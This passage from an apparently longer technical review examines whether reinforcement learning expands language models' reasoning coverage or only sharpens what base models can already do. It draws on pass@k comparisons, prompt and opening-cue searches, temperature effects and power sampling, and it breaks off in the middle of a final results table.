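Other studies, like Yang's, recorded gains and losses question by question. In *Reachability Is Not Realization* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues call a question realised if the model's default procedure answers it correctly, and reachable if at least one of K samples is correct. They compared base and RL-tuned models on 300 questions from DART-Math, with 200 samples per question at temperature 0.8.

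The realised share rose from 55.0 percent in the base model to 69.7 percent in DAPO-32B, but the reachable share fell from 96.0 to 82.7 percent, a loss of 40 questions. Doubling the budget to 400 samples on a subset of 150 questions did not recover the loss. DAPO-32B stayed at 85.3 percent, while the base model rose from 95.3 to 96.0 percent.

A SimpleRL model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a similar gain in realised questions, from 68.3 to 80.3 percent, but its reach barely fell, from 94.0 to 93.3 percent. DAPO's large loss of reach is therefore specific to its training or its behaviour under these settings, and a higher score does not always come with one.

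Li and colleagues also report that the base model could already reach every question the RL-tuned models newly answered. On DART-Math, however, DAPO's base model had failed to reach only 12 of the 300 questions, so there was little opportunity to find an exception. Their comparison of OLMo models avoids this problem, because the base model reached only 74.0 percent of 150 questions in 64 samples. RL on mathematics alone raised the realised share from 12.7 to 25.3 percent but lowered the reachable share from 74.0 to 60.7 percent. A version with supervised training on reasoning raised the realised share to 62.0 percent and the reachable share to 82.0 percent.

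The gains were largest on questions that the base model already solved in many of its samples. Of the questions that the base model did not answer correctly by default but got right in more than 35 percent of samples, the RL-tuned model answered 85 to 92 percent correctly by default.

ProRL is an important test case because its developers trained it for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles, hoping that prolonged RL would lead to new strategies. Yang's audit, with 128 tries per problem, found that ProRL lost more problems than it gained. Wu and colleagues got the same result with up to 8,192 tries for mathematics and 16,384 for puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its distilled starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance cannot easily explain the imbalance,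 because random misses would have produced about as many gains as losses if success rates had not changed.

ProRL lost 175 questions that the starting model had solved and gained 48 that it had missed, so its total coverage fell. The ratio of 175 to 48 exaggerates how rarely ProRL solved something new, because the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and missed only 841. ProRL lost 6.8 percent of the solved questions and gained 5.7 percent of the missed ones.

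The puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated tasks, show how much the outcome can vary within one model. Wu and colleagues tested the first version of ProRL on these tasks:

- **Hard graph colouring.** ProRL solved 96 percent of the problems with one try and its starting model solved 12 percent. Both reached 100 percent with 2,048 tries.
- **Counting legs.** ProRL led by 28 percent to 4 with one try but trailed by 30 to 40 with 1,024.
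- **One-dimensional grid puzzles and two other tasks.** ProRL still led at the largest number of tries on the curves.

### Tasks on which the RL-tuned model keeps its lead

The clearest counterexample to a general crossover comes from programming problems. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. They drew 1,024 responses to each question in a recent part of LiveCodeBench, and the RL-tuned model stayed about 10 points ahead of the distilled one at every k from 1 to 1,024. It also solved problems that the distilled model had failed in all 64 tries, 30 in one part of the benchmark and 23 in another.

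This constant lead does not fit the idea that RL only makes occasional successes more frequent. If RL did only that, the lead should shrink with more tries, because the starting model would eventually find the same solutions. The lead might still shrink beyond 1,024 tries, though that is already a large number. The starting model was distilled, so the result does not show that RL on a true base model would have the same effect.

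The lead also does not carry over to every test. In their audit, Wu and colleagues counted 28 questions gained and 56 lost by the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model across all benchmarks, including 23 gained and 47 lost outside mathematics. The non-mathematics totals combine LiveCodeBench with factual questions, science problems and puzzles, so the model can lead on code and still lose questions elsewhere.

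Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared tasks and sizes more systematically. They used RL to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on Guru, a dataset of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, program simulation and tables. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model overtook its RL-tuned version at k = 64, while the larger RL-tuned model stayed ahead at every k tested. On Zebra Puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, RL raised pass@k at both sizes. The smaller RL-tuned model stopped improving at about 32 tries, while the larger one kept improving.

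Their explanation is that pretraining includes a lot of mathematics and code but few such puzzles, so models have more left to learn from RL on the puzzles. The transfer results fit this explanation, since training on other subjects improved mathematics, code and science, while logic, simulation and tables improved only with training on the same kind of problem.

However, some of the gain on Zebra Puzzle may come from learning the answer format. The benchmark gives partial credit, yet five RL-tuned models not trained on Guru averaged at most 1.2 percent, compared with 39.4 and 45.2 percent for the Guru models. Such low scores suggest that the five models seldom wrote their answers in the form the scoring program expected. If the base models had the same problem, their scores would understate their reasoning ability even with many tries.

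### Agents that can search between steps

A model that uses tools can gather information during an attempt, so its success can depend on the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each has up to T rounds of interaction. (T here does not mean temperature.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset, and gave it a search tool that returned one paragraph at a time.

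The most demanding questions require two searches, one after the other. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed it. Extra tries cannot replace these searches. With no search allowed, the starting model solved 3 percent of these questions in 64 tries, compared with 77 percent when it had five rounds of search.

With five rounds, the RL-tuned agent scored 0.335 on a single try, slightly below its starting model's 0.363. The curves crossed near k = 4, and at k = 64 the RL-tuned agent led by 0.81 to 0.77. Usually it is the starting model that overtakes the RL-tuned one as k grows. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the agent lost some reliability through RL but gained the ability to solve problems that the starting model could not solve "at any sampling budget".

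The evidence is too weak to support that. The test had 100 questions of this type, and the lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If each of the six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 percent of the time. On 100 MATH-500 problems, which the training did not target, three were gained and three lost. A checkpoint from 150 steps earlier scored 0.78 on the search questions, almost level with the starting model. A model that fails a question 64 times might still solve it with more samples.

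The comparison with supervised training is somewhat stronger. A model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions solved 73 of the 100 test questions within 64 tries each, while the RL-tuned agent solved 81. The agent solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and missed one that the imitator solved. The imitator also used fewer distinct search sequences, about 15 per question against 45. Supervised training can therefore narrow coverage, as imitating one fixed search procedure did here.

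### Why the results differ

The comparisons vary in several ways at once. This table orders seven of them by the RL-tuned model's lead at the largest k, in percentage points:

| RL-tuned model | Starting model | Test | Lead with one try | Lead at largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | DART-Math | +14.7 | −13.3 (k = 200) |
| ProRL-1.5B, first version | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Counting legs | +24 | −10 (k = 1,024) |
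| GRPO, 450 steps | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Omni-MATH | +18.1 | −5.2 (k = 256) |
| SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | DART-Math | +12.0 | −0.7 (k = 200) |
| GRPO, 150 steps | Qwen2.5-7B (base) | MATH-500 | +39.9 | +1.0 (k = 256) |
| Search agent | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Two-step search | −2.8 | +4 (k = 64) |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | LiveCodeBench | about +10 | about +10 (k = 1,024) |

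Neither the type of starting model nor its size can be the whole explanation. ProRL and AceReason both began with distilled models, and Guru-32B and DAPO-32B both began with Qwen2.5-32B, yet on AIME 2024 that base model overtook DAPO-32B but not Guru-32B. The two models' training data differed, and so did the sampling settings, because Cheng and colleagues used temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7 as their standard. They also found that looser settings improved the RL-tuned model's pass@k at large k.

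The choice of task probably matters more. Most of ProRL's gains (39 of 48) were outside mathematics, and so were most of its losses. The gains are what one would expect if RL adds more where pretraining left gaps, but performance seems to change more in both directions on unfamiliar tasks.

Training length is another candidate. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that coverage first shrinks and later grows. In their simplified model, which looks at the choice of a single token v, the expected change in the token's score works out as

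E[Δz_v] = η × π(v) × (A(v) − Ā)

Here η is the learning rate, π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage (how much better than the group average its responses score), and Ā is the probability-weighted average advantage over all tokens. Because of the factor π(v), the probability of a good but rare option hardly changes at first, while that of a common and fairly good one grows quickly. Once the common option dominates, Ā mostly reflects its advantage, and a rare option that works better can gain on it whenever the model samples it.

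With rewards of 0 and 1, this second stage can happen only if the common approach still fails sometimes. If it always succeeds, a rare alternative has no advantage and nothing raises its probability. The data also do not follow the predicted order. In the GRPO run on Omni-MATH, pass@256 fell at every checkpoint up to step 450. Wu and colleagues found that coverage on AIME 2025 and Minerva rose at intermediate checkpoints but ended below where it started.

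There is better evidence that the number of responses per problem during training matters. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) found that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 responses per problem, and that its mathematics scores rose again with 512. A correct solution with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 85 percent of groups of 16, but from only 0.6 percent of groups of 512. *BroRL* also proves that, in a single update, sampled tokens can only increase the total probability of correct tokens, while unsampled tokens can reduce it, an effect that shrinks as the group grows.

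The proof treats each token's score as separately adjustable, so it leaves out interference between problems that share parameters. Better results also do not establish that the tuned model's coverage at hundreds of tries exceeds the starting model's. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the RL-tuned one. Limited resources kept that run to 220 steps.

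The choice of training problems may help explain AceReason's result. In the later stages of mathematics training, Chen and colleagues removed problems that the model already solved in more than 6 of 16 attempts, which reduces the incentive to concentrate further on familiar solutions. They also made only one update per batch of responses, because several updates caused entropy to collapse within about 100 steps. No experiment has isolated the effect of either choice on pass@1,024.

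Some of the differences between base and RL-tuned models come from the prompt format used in the evaluation. Li and colleagues tested GSM8K questions that the base model could answer but did not answer by default. The RL-tuned model answered 46.4 percent of them with its own prompt format and 19.2 percent with the base model's.

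## Choosing the prompt and the first words of the response

The prompt format altered Li and colleagues' results for an RL-tuned model, and it can change a base model's score by as much as RL does. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores anywhere from 0 to 75 percent depending on the text around the problem. RL takes it to about 79 percent, so the apparent gain can be anywhere from about 4 to about 79 points, depending on which base score is used.

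### Why a base model needs the right prompt

A base model only continues text, so a good prompt has to make a worked solution a likelier continuation than a bare answer or another problem. Small details can determine which one the model produces. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained an RL-tuned version of its open model Olmo-3-7B with a prompt that ends with a reminder, missing its full stop, to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:". In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave this prompt to the base model, and most responses began by supplying the full stop. Those responses were right 71.6 percent of the time when a blank line came next, compared with 24.8 percent when only a single line break did.

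After the blank line, the next word was "Okay" in 95 percent of cases, which usually led into a long worked solution. After a single line break, the most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem". In one test problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the model has to find the total number of students. After "Answer", the model wrote 1002 and stopped, but after "Okay" it reasoned for 335 tokens and reached the correct answer, 1251.

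RL changes this by rewarding correct responses to one particular prompt thousands of times. Openings that lead to bare guesses become rare, and the trained model no longer needs help to start well on that prompt.

### Chat templates

A chat template is fixed text that marks who is speaking in a conversation. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) prints two that recur in RL research. The Qwen-Math template uses special markers for the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn, and includes an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The R1 template describes in ordinary prose a conversation between a user and an assistant, who puts the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The paper used the R1 template for Llama-3.1-8B because that model had no pretrained special markers.

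In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether templates make base models answer questions. They gave six base models 500 problems from the MATH training set and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template.

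With greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 percent on MATH-500 when the prompt contained only the problem. It scored 61.6 percent when four worked examples came first, 50.6 percent with the Qwen-Math template and 0.0 percent with the R1 template. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained the model on questions followed directly by their answers, so any template makes the prompt less like the training data. They had no access to that data, and infer this from the scores and from Qwen's published statement that pretraining included chat data.

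A poor template also inflates the gain from RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately with each template. Before training, its average over five mathematics tests was 7.9 percent with the R1 template, 24.2 percent with the Qwen-Math template and 33.1 percent with no template. After training on suitable problems, all three versions reached about 40 percent. The gains were therefore about 32, 16 and 7 points, respectively, even though the starting weights were identical. Much of the 32-point gain restored performance that the R1 template had suppressed.

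### One worked example in the prompt

Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt to show a base model that a solution should come next and how it should end. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that a single example can produce most of the improvement that RL does.

Their main experiment trained models on one problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. As a control, they left the model untrained and put the same problem in its prompt, with a solution that the model had written. These are the MATH-500 scores, in percent:

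| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| First of Qwen's official examples | 34.6 | 54.0 |
| All four official examples | 49.8 | 59.2 |
| Sail problem as a worked example | 59.0 | 75.4 |
| RL on the sail problem | 72.8 | 79.2 |

Putting the sail problem in the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 24.4 points, compared with 28.2 for RL. The prompted model scored higher than the RL-trained model on Minerva, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, but much lower on AIME 2024 (15.8 percent against 23.8) and AMC 2023. For the smaller model, the prompt produced about five-eighths of RL's MATH-500 gain.

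The sail problem is an unusual worked example. The first official example raised the larger model's score by 3 points and slightly lowered the smaller one's. Wang, Yang and colleagues also used RL to find the sail problem. They trained the smaller model on 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each one varied during training, and the sail problem came first. Someone with only a base model could not have chosen it this way. The result shows what the untrained weights can do with a good prompt, but it doesn't show that such a prompt is easy to find.

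Part of the improvement may come from more responses ending properly. Up to about 20 percent of the larger model's MATH-500 responses, and 40 percent of the smaller one's, ended in repeated text, which can keep a response from reaching a final answer.

Worked examples can help or hurt a base model's score, so an evaluator cannot assume that a few-shot prompt favors the model. In tests by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, four standard examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.5 to 18.7 percent on MATH-500. With the same examples, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8 percent, compared with 42.2 percent using Ai2's prompt and no examples. Qwen3-14B scored 52.3 percent with the examples, 20 points below its score with a plain request for a boxed answer.

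### Searching for an opening cue

A worked example adds hundreds of tokens of mathematics to the prompt. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tried something much smaller, an opening cue of one or two tokens. Let x be the prompt, c the opening of the response and y the rest. The probability of the whole response splits into two factors:

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to open with c, and the second is how it continues from there. The success rate on a problem is then a weighted average over openings:

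p = Σ_c P(c | x) × p_c

where p_c is the success rate after opening c. A model can have a low p because it seldom picks a good opening, even if it does well after one. Supplying c and letting the model write the rest, which is called prefilling, measures p_c directly and changes no weights.

Their search for a good cue uses no answer key:

1. A beam search, which extends the most promising partial texts one token at a time, finds the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model is most likely to write, averaged over 100 MATH training problems.
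2. For each opening, the model writes 16 responses to each of 30 MATH training problems.
3. The search drops any opening that leaves responses without an answer much more often than no cue does (by more than 10 points).
4. It keeps the opening whose final answers agree most, meaning the one with the lowest average entropy.

Entropy here means the entropy of the final answers to one problem: H = −Σ_a q(a) log₂ q(a), where q(a) is the share of the 16 responses that give answer a. If all 16 responses give the same answer, H is 0. If 12 give the answer 7 and four give the answer 6, H is 0.81 bits. If all 16 answers differ, H is 4 bits.

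Agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. One of the 20 candidate openings for Olmo-3-7B began with a line break and "Problem". It had the fifth-lowest entropy, far lower than with no cue, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was only 6.3 percent. Even so, the opening that the search selected scored 77.3 percent, close to the best score of 78.4 percent that Wang, Dravid and colleagues found when they tested 500 openings on MATH-500 itself.

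The selected cue for Olmo-3-7B was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". For Qwen3-14B it was "Alright" and a comma. Each model used the same cue for every problem in every test, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The RL-tuned Olmo is Ai2's own release, while Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained the Qwen one themselves, for 300 steps on MATH. Scores are in percent:

| Model and test | Measure | Base | Base with cue | RL-tuned |
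|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | pass@1 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | pass@16 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 97.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | pass@16 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | pass@1 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | pass@16 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | pass@1 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
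| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | pass@16 | 37.9 | 61.5 | 57.5 |

With one try on MATH-500, the two-token cue raised the score about as much as RL did for both models. On harder problems, the cue fell short of RL for Olmo-3-7B. It gave only about half of the RL gain on AIME 2024, and the RL-tuned model also scored higher on AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. Ai2's training seems to have added something that the cue does not supply. For Qwen3-14B, the cue did about as well as RL on the mathematics tests, but it lowered the score on HumanEval, the Python test, from 86.3 to 82.6 percent.

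Some models gain little or nothing from a cue. With Ai2's prompt, none of the cues tested on Llama-3.1-8B raised its score above 2 percent, and with worked examples every cue lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already writes solutions without a cue, so the best one added under 3 points, and "Okay" lowered the score by 3.

### How the cue changes pass@k

The cue raised Olmo-3-7B's pass@1 on MATH-500 by nearly 36 points but its pass@16 by only 1.4. The main reason is probably that the base model already begins about 28 percent of its ordinary responses with the cue (the full stop, blank line and "Okay"). If each response has that chance, all 16 responses will lack the cue only 0.5 percent of the time (0.72¹⁶).

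Qwen3-14B assigns its cue a probability of about 4 percent, so there is about a 52 percent chance (0.96¹⁶) that none of 16 ordinary responses begins with it. That fits the much larger gain in its pass@16 on AIME 2024, from 37.9 to 61.5 percent. With 128 responses, the chance that none begins with the cue would fall to about 0.5 percent. It would be somewhat higher at temperature 0.6, which makes unlikely openings less likely.

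By this reasoning, a cue should matter most at small k and have little effect after hundreds of tries. It could even lower pass@k at large k, because fixing the opening excludes any solution that the model reaches only from a different start. Wang, Dravid and colleagues report results only up to 16 tries, so their data don't show how a cue would move the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found. On MATH-500, the cued Olmo-3-7B base model reverses the usual order, leading the RL-tuned model by 2.9 points with one try and trailing it by 2.2 with 16.

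### How much of RL's effect lies in the opening

RL makes the same cues more likely. In 300-step runs by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, the probability of Olmo-3-7B's cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability of Qwen3-14B's cue rose from 0.04 to 0.58.

They also compared the two models token by token. At each position in a response, they gave the base and RL-tuned models the same preceding text and measured how far their next-token probabilities differed, using the KL divergence:

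D = Σ_v P_RL(v) × log( P_RL(v) / P_base(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and D is 0 if the two models give every token the same probability. The divergence was largest at the first two positions and small afterwards. This held for text from either model and in both directions of the measure. Small differences per token can add up over a response of several thousand tokens, so the later changes may still be important.

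To test how much the opening matters, a swap experiment had one model write the response up to the first blank line and two tokens beyond it, and the other model write the rest. The base model scored 77.7 percent on MATH-500 when it continued the RL-tuned model's openings, slightly above the RL-tuned model's own 75.1 percent. The RL-tuned model scored only 43.7 percent when it continued the base model's openings, close to the base model's own 41.7 percent. On this test, almost all of RL's single-try gain depended on how the response began. The swapped opening can be longer than two tokens, but in 99 percent of the RL-tuned model's responses the blank line was followed by "Okay" and a comma.

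The cue could also have worked simply by making responses longer, since it raised their average length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. Two checks count against this:

- **Other long openings.** Some openings produced responses twice as long as the cue's but scored below no cue at all. Ten random openings also lengthened the responses, and their scores ranged from 27 to 47 percent.
- **Equal token budgets.** Wang, Dravid and colleagues cut every response off after a fixed number of tokens and graded what remained. The cue was ahead of no cue at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards, and it reached the RL-tuned model's accuracy with about half the tokens.

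Using the extra tokens to draw more samples was also less efficient. A majority vote over ordinary responses from Olmo-3-7B needed nine samples, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued response.

### Why "Okay" works: the "chicken" experiment

The word "Okay" gives no information about how to solve a problem. Wang, Dravid and colleagues traced its effect to mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. In Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces (long machine-written solutions) begin with "Okay".

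To test whether this association caused the effect, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the data and repeated the training from the same checkpoint, with the same data order and random seed. After training on the original data, the model solved 2.4 percent of MATH-500 when its response had to start with "Chicken". After training on the edited data, it solved 37.2 percent with the same opening, almost as many as with "Okay" (38.3 percent). At full scale, after 100 billion tokens, the "Chicken" opening scored 76.9 percent with the edited data, against 18.2 percent for the model trained on the original data.

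"Okay" still helped after the edit, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. To remove this effect, Wang, Dravid and colleagues also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts. The model then responded to "Okay," by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2 percent.

A cue is therefore specific to a model's training data, and an evaluator has to search again for each new model. The experiment also shows how much a "base" model may already have learned before RL. Olmo-3-7B had been trained on many long worked solutions, so it is unsurprising that RL could improve its score by making it start its responses as those solutions do. RL might not have this effect on a base model trained without such data.

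### RL-tuned models away from their training prompt

One might expect RL to make a model less sensitive to its prompt. With the prompt it was trained on, it does: adding the cue to the RL-tuned Olmo-3-7B changes its MATH-500 score by only 0.3 points. With a different prompt, much of the benefit of RL disappears. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested each model with both Ai2's prompt and the plain request for a boxed answer. RL used Ai2's prompt for the Olmo models and the boxed one for Qwen. These are pass@1 scores on MATH-500:

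| Model | Prompt | Base | Base with cue | RL-tuned | RL gain without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Used in RL | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 32.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Other | 35.2 | 73.6 | 52.8 | 17.6 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Used in RL | 69.8 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 19.9 |
| Olmo-3-32B | Other | 46.0 | 91.5 | 54.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Used in RL | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Other | 55.3 | 71.6 | 58.3 | 3.0 |

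Changing the prompt lowered each RL-tuned model's score more than its base model's. The RL-tuned Olmo-3-32B lost 35 points, but a cue brought it back to 92.4 percent, so the model still had the ability. RL had taught it how to begin a response to one prompt, and this did not transfer to the new prompt. Some of the Olmo models' loss may also be due to format, because the grader for the boxed prompt does not check for the "Answer:" line that RL taught those models to write.

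### The same prompt for both models, or the best prompt for each

Yue and colleagues gave the base and RL-tuned models identical prompts without worked examples. The argument for identical prompts is that any difference in scores must then come from the weights, if nothing else differs. Worked examples might give the base model a method that it would not have used by itself, and an evaluator who tunes prompts has many chances to favour one side.

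The weakness of a shared prompt is that it can favour the RL-tuned model. The prompt was either the one used in RL training or the benchmark's default. If it was the training prompt, the RL-tuned model has been trained with that exact text and the base model has not. This handicap makes the main finding of Yue and colleagues more convincing, since their base models overtook the RL-tuned ones at large k despite it. It makes claims about pass@1 less convincing, because a prompt that doesn't suit the base model inflates the gain from RL.

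Giving each model its best prompt removes the handicap, but "best" can only mean the best prompt that someone found, and different searches find different ones. Wang, Dravid and colleagues also ran GEPA, a method in which another language model proposes and revises prompts after seeing which answers were right. Even with that feedback, GEPA's best opening for Olmo-3-7B scored 67.0 percent on MATH-500, 11 points less than the two-token cue. RL would seem to add 8 points over GEPA's opening but nothing over the cue.

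The search must also treat both models alike. Each should get the same set of candidate prompts and the same number of trial responses, on problems outside the test. Otherwise the evaluator has merely moved the handicap to the RL-tuned model. For Olmo-3-32B, the best score among the prompts and cues in these experiments was 91.5 percent before RL and 92.4 percent after it. The measured gain is therefore 19.9 points with the training prompt, 8.3 with the other prompt and 0.9 with the best combination for each model. (The last figure compares prompts by their test scores, so a strict version would choose between them on other problems.)

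Whether to use a base model with a searched cue as the baseline depends on the claim. If the claim is that RL made a model more useful to people who type in a question and read the reply, the ordinary prompt is fair, because those people will not search for a cue. They benefit when RL makes the model start its response well without one.

The cued base model is the better baseline for testing a claim that RL taught a model to reason. The cue contains no mathematics or instructions, it is the same for every problem, and the search for it uses no correct answers. The search also takes fairly little compute. Testing 20 openings on 30 problems with 16 responses each takes 9,600 responses, while the 300-step RL runs generated 153,600, although the search allowed each response four times as many tokens. If a two-token cue reproduces a gain from RL, the base model could already do the reasoning.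 By this standard, Olmo-3-7B's single-try score on MATH-500 shows little reasoning that RL taught it, but the RL model's 12-point lead over the cued base model on AIME 2024 still needs another explanation.

A search over opening cues alone, however, would have found nothing for Llama-3.1-8B, which needed worked examples, and little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which did best with the sail problem in its prompt. A fair search should therefore also include the bare problem, a chat template and a few worked examples.

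## Choosing temperature, top-p and the token limit

Most comparisons give both models the same temperature, top-p and token limit, but the same settings can affect the two models differently. RL usually lowers a model's entropy, so at the same temperature the base model's responses vary more. RL can also double the length of a response, so a token limit that is long enough for the base model can cut off the RL-tuned model's responses.

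### What temperature does to the odds

At each step the model gives every token v a score z_v. Sampling at temperature T turns the scores into probabilities:

P_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum is over the whole vocabulary. The odds of token a over token b are exp((z_a − z_b) / T), which equals their odds at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T.

Suppose a base model is choosing between two tokens, A and B, and the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A at T = 1. At T = 0.6 the odds become 4^(1/0.6), or about 10 to 1, so A has a probability of 91 percent. Now suppose that RL only doubles both tokens' scores. The odds become 16 to 1 at T = 1 and about 102 to 1 at T = 0.6, where A now has a probability of 99 percent. If a response contains 20 such choices, then at T = 0.6 the base model picks B at least once in 85 percent of responses, and the RL-tuned model does so in 18 percent.

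Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the temperature. At T = 0.6, this RL-tuned model samples exactly as the base model does at T = 0.3. If RL had changed every score at every step in this way, lowering the base model's temperature would give the same gain without training.

Top-p can widen the difference. Sampling programs usually apply it after the temperature. In the example, with a threshold of 0.95 and T = 0.6, top-p keeps both tokens for the base model but only a for the RL-tuned model, which therefore always outputs a. Token b would become available again once the temperature reached about 0.94.

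A temperature setting is therefore hard to interpret without top-p. With the Guru settings of Cheng and colleagues (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7), even the base model in the example would always pick a, because a's 80 percent already exceeds the top-p threshold. This happens even though the temperature is higher than the 0.6 that Yue and colleagues use with a top-p of 0.95.

### Sharpening whole responses without training

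In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du give the strongest version of the argument that some of RL's gain needs no training. They sharpen the base model's distribution over whole responses, instead of one token at a time:

P_α(y | x) ∝ P(y | x)^α

"Reasoning with Sampling" approximately samples whole responses with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the base model's probability of the response. The paper calls this the power distribution and uses α = 4 for mathematics. Sampling each token at T = 1/α gives a different distribution, because it sharpens the next-token probabilities without accounting for how the response can continue.

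Suppose, in a variation on an example from the paper, that one possible response begins with a and has a probability of 0.40, while three begin with b and have a probability of 0.20 each. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each whole response. The total weight is 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 for b, so a response starts with a 57 percent of the time. Sampling at T = 0.5 instead squares the total probability of each beginning, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for a and 0.60² = 0.36 for b. The most likely whole response, the one beginning with a, is then sampled only 31 percent of the time, down from 40 percent.

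Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program keeps or rejects the new version at random. A version with a higher probability under the base model has a better chance of being kept, after a correction for how likely the model was to propose it.
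4. After ten such attempts, the model starts the next block.

No step uses an answer key. These are the single-try results on MATH-500, in percent:

| Starting model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

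For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature alone raises the score by 19.4 points, power sampling by 25.2, and RL by 28.9. For Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature gives just over half of RL's gain. On HumanEval, the Python test, power sampling beats the RL-tuned version of both Qwen models, though their RL training used only mathematics. The Phi results are less informative because RL hardly changed that model's MATH-500 score and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent.

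Power sampling also avoids much of the usual loss in pass@k at large k. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it solved more problems than the RL-tuned model at every k above 1 and matched the base model at the largest k. The method needs more computing time because it generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a faster approximation that takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding.

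The power distribution itself is probably not responsible for these gains. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the sampling programs do not reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. At high α, almost all the changes that Karan and Du's program accepts make the response more likely. A much simpler method reproduced most of the gains from a related sampler. It writes several responses in parallel and, at intervals, keeps and copies the most probable ones. When Talwar and colleagues instead trained a model to match the power distribution closely, its advantage over low temperature was noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks. The gains seem to come from choosing responses to which the base model already assigns high probability.

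That is still a way to improve without any correctness reward, so the MATH-500 results remain awkward for a claim that RL taught these models to reason. But the method does much less on harder problems and with a stronger RL-tuned model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with a version that they had trained with GRPO:

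| Test | Greedy | T = 0.6 | Power sampling | RL-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
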